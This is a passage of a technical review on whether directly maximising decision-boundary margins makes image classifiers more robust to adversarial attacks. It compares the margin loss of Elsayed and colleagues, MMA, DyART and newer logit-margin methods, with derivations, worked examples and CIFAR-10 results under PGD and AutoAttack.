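Still, a poor ranking is probably not the main reason these methods disappointed. By the time MAIL starts weighting images, the network is already fairly robust, and its logit margins probably rank most pairs correctly. The analysis by Kanai and colleagues suggests that the problem is instead the weights, which reduce the protection of easy images without helping hard ones much. Running GAIRAT with measured margins in place of step counts would help separate the two explanations. If its robustness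 under AutoAttack stayed low, a better proxy for the margin would not be enough to fix the method.

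## Does maximising margins directly make classifiers more robust?

Maximising margins directly makes classifiers slightly more robust if the weight updates actually increase the margins. DyART, Xu and colleagues' method of training on measured margins, has 54.69% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The same network has 53.20% with plain adversarial training and 54.28% with TRADES. MMA, an older margin method, scored only 44.02% in this comparison. A third margin method, older than both, showed no robustness to AutoAttack in a later test on a smaller network.

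Each method has to estimate an image's distance to the decision boundary and change the weights to increase that distance. How a method changes the weights seems to matter more than how accurately it estimates the distance.

### A distance estimate from one division

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, turned the division that DeepFool uses into a training loss. For an image $x$ of class $y$ and a wrong class $j$, they estimate the distance to the boundary between the two classes as

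$$\tilde{R}_j(x) = \frac{z^y(x) - z^j(x)}{\|\nabla_x z^y(x) - \nabla_x z^j(x)\|_*}.$$

The estimate is negative if the wrong class has the higher score. The loss is the shortfall from a target distance $\gamma$:

$$\max\{0,\; \gamma - \tilde{R}_j(x)\}.$$

With a target of 1, an image at an estimated distance of 0.8 has a loss of 0.2, and a misclassified image 0.3 beyond the boundary has a loss of 1.3. The method either sums the losses for all the wrong classes or keeps only the largest. It also adds a small amount of cross-entropy, which speeds up training.

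The same formula applies to a hidden layer if that layer's output replaces $x$. The loss then penalises a small distance between the image's internal representation and the boundary. In experiments by Elsayed and colleagues, networks trained with targets at several layers resisted attacks better than those with a target only at the input.

An exact weight update requires differentiating the gradient in the denominator, which takes a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues therefore treat the denominator as a constant during each update and recompute it at the next step. On MNIST this made little difference to accuracy. Training with this method took 20% to 60% longer than ordinary training, whereas ten-step PGD training needs eleven times as many passes through the network as ordinary training.

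### Why the constant denominator matters

Suppose a classifier on a line has the score $ax + b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$. The boundary is at $-1$, so a positive point at $2$ has a margin of 3. With a constant denominator, the method only raises the score at the clean point. A gradient step of size 0.1 changes $a$ to 1.2 and $b$ to 1.1. The score rises from 3 to 3.5, but the boundary moves to $-0.92$ and the margin shrinks to 2.92.

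The true gradient of the margin follows from the boundary speed formula:

$$\nabla_\theta R(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x})}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_*}.$$

Both gradients on the right are evaluated at the closest boundary point $\hat{x}$, not at the clean image. In the example, $\hat{x} = -1$, and raising the score there means lowering the slope. A step of the same size changes $a$ to 0.9 and $b$ to 1.1, which increases the margin to 3.22.

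A constant denominator also rewards a network for scaling up all its scores. The true gradient does not, because the logit margin is zero at the closest boundary point and stays zero when the scores are scaled.

The target distances may have added to the problem. Elsayed and colleagues used targets of 200 or 1,000 on MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two MNIST images can be at most 28 apart in the $\ell_2$ norm and 1 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so no true margin at the input could reach the target in either norm. The loss would then keep penalising margins that were already safe.

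The reported gains in robustness came from tests with FGSM and an iterative version of it. On ImageNet at a budget of 0.1, about six times the usual one, the margin network had 44% accuracy under FGSM and an ordinary network had 33%. An ordinary network should have almost no accuracy at such a large budget, so the attack was too weak to tell much about margins. (The loss did have other benefits. With 80% of the MNIST training labels randomised, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.4%.)

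### MMA trains at the boundary

Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training also penalises the shortfall from a target distance, but Ding and colleagues enlarge the margin by lowering the loss at the closest boundary point. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i \text{ correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - R(x_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{j \text{ wrong}} \ell(x_j, y_j; \theta).$$

Once an image's margin reaches the cap $d_{\max}$, the method stops enlarging it. Misclassified images have no margin to enlarge, so the method uses an ordinary classification loss for them.

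Ding and colleagues proved that a suitable gradient step on the logit loss at the closest boundary point increases the margin, provided there is only one such point. This corresponds to the favourable case of their theorem on adversarial training, in which the budget equals the margin. They extended the result to ReLU networks, whose losses aren't smooth.

To find an approximate boundary point, MMA stores a perturbation length for each training image and does the following:

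1. Run PGD with the stored length as the budget.
2. If the attack succeeds, shorten the perturbation without changing its direction until it just reaches the boundary. If it fails, lengthen it in the same way, up to a maximum.
3. Store the new length for the next visit.

For example, if PGD succeeds at 6/255, the method tries 3/255. If that is too short, it tries 4.5/255, and it continues halving the interval in this way, a search called bisection.

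For each correctly classified image with a margin below the cap, the weight update then uses two thirds of the cross-entropy at the boundary point plus one third of the cross-entropy at the original image (the clean loss). Correctly classified images with margins above the cap contribute only one third of their clean loss, while misclassified images contribute all of it. Ding and colleagues added the clean loss because, without it, the loss around each image became so flat that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

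### What MMA approximates

Bisection finds where one line crosses the boundary. The line's direction comes from a PGD attack run at a different budget, and the boundary may be closer in another direction, so the search tends to overestimate the distance.

MMA also searches for the boundary of the SLM-margin, where the true class has a probability of one half, rather than the decision boundary. This tends to reduce the estimated distance. The two errors can partly cancel, but they may differ in size.

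MMA's weight update is also approximate because it leaves out the denominator of the margin gradient, which measures how steeply the logit margin changes at the boundary. If that slope is 5 for one image and 20 for another, the true gradient divides their contributions by 5 and 20 respectively. MMA skips this division, so the image with the steeper slope counts four times too much relative to the other.

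Finally, MMA gives a margin of 1/255 no more weight than one of 20/255 if both are below the cap. It therefore maximises the average of the capped margins without prioritising the smallest. In the earlier example with one vulnerable negative point and two safer positive ones, MMA would move the boundary towards the negative point, because this would increase two margins and reduce only one.

### DyART keeps the denominator

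Xu and colleagues designed DyART to reduce conflicting dynamics among the training images. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the clean images plus $\lambda$ times the average of a cost $h(R)$ over the correctly classified images:

$$h(R) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{\alpha} e^{-\alpha R} & \text{if } R < r_0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Brooks and colleagues give the CIFAR-10 settings as $\alpha = 3$, $r_0 = 16/255$ and $\lambda = 1{,}000$. For a margin below the cut-off $r_0$, the gradient of the cost is

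$$\nabla_\theta h(R(x)) = -e^{-\alpha R(x)} \; \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x})}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_*}.$$

This is the true gradient of the margin, weighted by $e^{-\alpha R}$. DyART finds $\hat{x}$ with FAB, so the gradient's accuracy depends on how accurately FAB finds that point. Computing the gradient requires no second derivatives, because a program can treat $\hat{x}$ as fixed once FAB has found it.

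With ten classes, FAB would normally have to compute gradients for every wrong class at each iteration. DyART avoids this by combining the wrong classes into a soft logit margin:

$$\phi_\beta(x) = z^y(x) - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\beta z^j(x)}.$$

The closest boundary point is then the nearest input with $\phi_\beta = 0$. As $\beta$ grows, this soft boundary approaches the real one. MMA uses the same formula with $\beta = 1$, and DyART uses $\beta = 5$. With ten classes, the soft logit margin can be below the real one by up to 2.2 in MMA and 0.44 in DyART.

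In the three-class linear classifier from earlier, the training point has a true $\ell_2$ margin of 0.707. Its distance to the soft boundary is 0.706 with $\beta = 5$ but only 0.307 with $\beta = 1$. However, the boundary with $\beta = 1$ has a single closest point, so training on it treats both wrong classes equally. With $\beta = 5$, two points are equally close, and training on only one of them can bring the other side of the boundary nearer.

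DyART begins with a burn-in period of ordinary training because its loss term for margins applies only to correctly classified images, and an untrained network has few of those.

The three methods compare as follows:

| | Elsayed and colleagues | MMA | DyART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance estimate | One division at the clean image | PGD, then bisection along one line | FAB |
| Input used for the weight gradient | Clean image | Approximate boundary point | Approximate boundary point |
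| Division by the slope | Yes, using the slope at the clean image | No | Yes, using the slope at the boundary |
| Boundary | Exact, one per wrong class | Soft, $\beta = 1$ | Soft, $\beta = 5$ |
| Preference for small margins | None below the target | None below the cap | Slight below the cut-off |

### How much does DyART favour small margins?

With the published settings, DyART's cost function only weakly favours the most vulnerable images, although its exponential form suggests a strong preference. The function compares the margin $R$ directly with 16/255, so $R$ must be on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. All the relevant margins are small numbers on that scale, and the exponential changes little across them.

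| Margin | Weight $e^{-3R}$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 4/255 | 0.95 |
| 8/255 | 0.91 |
| Just below 16/255 | 0.83 |
| 16/255 or more | 0 |

An image on the boundary counts only about 1.2 times as much as one that is almost 16/255 away. For a margin of 1/255 to count twice as much as one of 8/255, $\alpha$ would have to be about 25.

DyART could therefore make the same trade as MMA. Suppose the vulnerable negative point has a margin of 4/255 and the two positive points have margins of 8/255. The negative point then has a weight of 0.95 and the positive points have a combined weight of 1.82, so the boundary moves towards the negative point. The cut-off has a larger effect than the exponential because it removes the images that are already safe. In the network that Xu and colleagues trained with plain adversarial training, about 70% of the test images had margins between zero and 16/255. DyART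 would give all of these images similar weights.

Even so, DyART reduced the share of shrinking margins. Xu and colleagues took one training step with each method from the network trained on ordinary images, and measured the boundary speeds of the images with the smallest margins. The speed was negative, meaning the margin was shrinking, for 29.2% of these images under standard adversarial training and 15.3% under DyART. The 29.2% is close to the figures for vulnerable points in general, so standard adversarial training doesn't seem to shrink the smallest margins more often than those of other vulnerable points.

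The exponential weights probably don't explain much of this improvement. It more likely comes from DyART's gradient, which points directly towards a larger margin. This makes an image's own contribution in the boundary speed formula always positive, as long as the search has found the right boundary point, whereas in adversarial training that contribution can be negative. Other images in the batch can still outweigh the positive contribution in DyART, which may be why 15.3% of the margins shrank.

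### Results on CIFAR-10

DyART's lead of 0.41 points over TRADES, or 41 of the 10,000 test images, is small enough to be noise. When Ye and colleagues repeated training runs of several related methods, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy was typically 0.1 to 0.5 points. DyART's lead of 1.5 points over plain adversarial training is less likely to be noise.

TRADES is more robust than DyART at test budgets of 12/255 and 16/255, which is somewhat surprising because DyART explicitly enlarges margins up to 16/255. But TRADES tends to produce many large margins along with more clean errors, and clean errors matter less at large test budgets, where most images fail anyway. Xu and colleagues also report that DyART is more robust than earlier defences on Tiny-ImageNet.

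With generated training images, DyART reached 63.89% at 8/255. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 67.31% with a network of the same size, using TRADES. They used 20 million additional images and DyART used 10 million, so the 3.4-point difference doesn't show which objective is better. It does show that DyART hasn't produced the most robust network of this size. The gain from generated data was also much larger than DyART's gain over plain adversarial training.

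MMA looked better in its designers' own tests, which used PGD and attacks transferred from other networks:

| Training | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Adversarial training at 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| MMA, cap of 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, cap of 20/255 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% |
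| MMA, cap of 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

MMA was at least easy to tune. A cap of 32/255 worked well, even though the network correctly classified fewer than 1% of the test images under attacks of that size. Standard adversarial training collapsed at a smaller fixed budget of 24/255. MMA with the largest cap also did about as well as a vote among several networks trained at different budgets, and it takes much less computation.

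But TRADES was far ahead of MMA at 8/255, and later tests were less favourable to MMA. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* compares MMA with a method that adjusts each image's training budget without searching for the boundary. That method beat MMA by 2.06 points under 20-step PGD and by 9.64 points under AutoAttack, so PGD seems to have overstated MMA's robustness.

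The reason may differ from GAIRAT's. An attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss had revealed GAIRAT's weakness, but MMA was slightly ahead of the adjusted-budget method under that attack. Ding and colleagues had also tested their networks with SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients. It found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, but they ran it on only 100 images.

### Which parts of DyART matter?

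Brooks and colleagues tested this by starting with the loss of Elsayed and colleagues and adding parts of DyART. They trained VGG-16, an older and smaller network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They simplified the original loss by using only the input layer and the highest-scoring wrong class. The next table shows the best version of each variant under APGD with the cross-entropy loss.

| Training | Clean | APGD | AutoAttack |
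|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Loss of Elsayed and colleagues | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, $\lambda = 25$ | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB distances and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
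| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The exponential cost with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ does far better than the other methods against APGD, but its robustness disappears under AutoAttack. DyART's accuracy hardly changes between the two attacks.

One possible explanation is the constant denominator, which rewards large scores. Large scores can make APGD with cross-entropy fail, but not AutoAttack's other version of PGD. Brooks and colleagues don't report how large the scores were, but one could test the explanation by dividing the scores by a constant and running APGD again.

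More accurate distances didn't help without the margin gradient. FAB even lowered accuracy under APGD from 14.29% to 5.40%. A distance depends on the weights only through the position of the boundary point. If a program treats that point as fixed and has no separate formula for the margin gradient, even an exact distance gives no information about how to change the weights.

Brooks and colleagues conclude that an accurate margin gradient greatly improves robustness and that penalising small margins more heavily also helps, but the table doesn't support the second conclusion well. With $\lambda = 25$, the exponential cost did slightly worse than burn-in alone. The large increase came when they raised $\lambda$ to 1,000, which made the whole margin term forty times stronger. If they kept $\alpha$ at 3 in these variants, as they did for DyART, the exponential was almost a straight line over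 the relevant range.

They didn't try the original loss with $\lambda = 1{,}000$. Their search for the best setting covered values from 10 to 25, and the highest worked best. A larger value might have raised APGD accuracy without any exponential.

The conclusion about the margin gradient is more plausible, but DyART also differs from the other variants in several ways at once, because it combines FAB, the soft boundary, the exponential cost and the margin gradient. The gradient also doesn't guarantee robustness. The DyART network with the highest clean accuracy scored 84.89% on clean images, 18.77% under APGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack. It used the same loss as the robust DyART network, and only ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, could differ between the two.

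Brooks and colleagues didn't train a network with plain adversarial training, so their study can't show whether DyART was worth the extra computation on VGG-16. DyART's 33.24% is also far below the 54.69% that Xu and colleagues reported. Xu and colleagues used a larger network and averaged its weights, which Brooks and colleagues avoided so that they could isolate the effect of the loss.

### Newer methods and the return to logit margins

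Recent work mostly trains on logit margins and tries to stop the network from raising them just by making its scores steeper. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes one such method, Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced in 2018. During training, it adds $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to the score of every wrong class, where $c$ is the required $\ell_2$ margin and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the network. If the true class still has the highest score, the image has a certified margin of at least $c$.

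In the first example of a linear classifier, the scores were 3.6 and −0.4, and $L$ was about 3.86. For a required margin of 0.5, the method adds 2.73 to the wrong class's score, raising it from −0.4 to 2.33. The true class still wins with 3.6. Scaling up the scores doesn't help, because $L$ grows with them. The method is harder to use on deep networks. According to Ding and colleagues, limiting the slope over the whole input space often reduces accuracy, while limiting it only at the training images gives too little information about the space around them.

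*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) controls margins more softly, by setting a target for the logit margin and penalising inconsistent outputs. In its theory, certified robustness depends on the ratio of the logit margin to the network's sensitivity. The loss of Elsayed and colleagues also divides a logit margin by a slope, but this paper's loss has one term for the numerator and another for the denominator.

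*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) proposes a similar combination but aims to make a network's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Its objective raises the logit margin at adversarial inputs and discourages large drops in that margin from the clean image to the perturbed one.

ExGrad, the method of Ye and colleagues that chooses each update by its measured effect on logit margins, handles scale by dividing each adversarial logit margin by the standard deviation of the image's scores. It then gives the image a weight of $1/(1 + e^r)$, where $r$ is the result of that division. An image with $r = 0$ therefore counts about four times as much as one with $r = 2$, so ExGrad favours vulnerable images much more strongly than DyART does.

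The gains are still modest under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, the cautious setting of ExGrad reached 53.98% accuracy, compared with 51.84% for plain adversarial training. Adversarial weight perturbation alone reached 53.51%, so most of that gain doesn't require ExGrad. As on the smaller network, a bolder setting raised PGD accuracy but lowered AutoAttack accuracy, to 52.65%.
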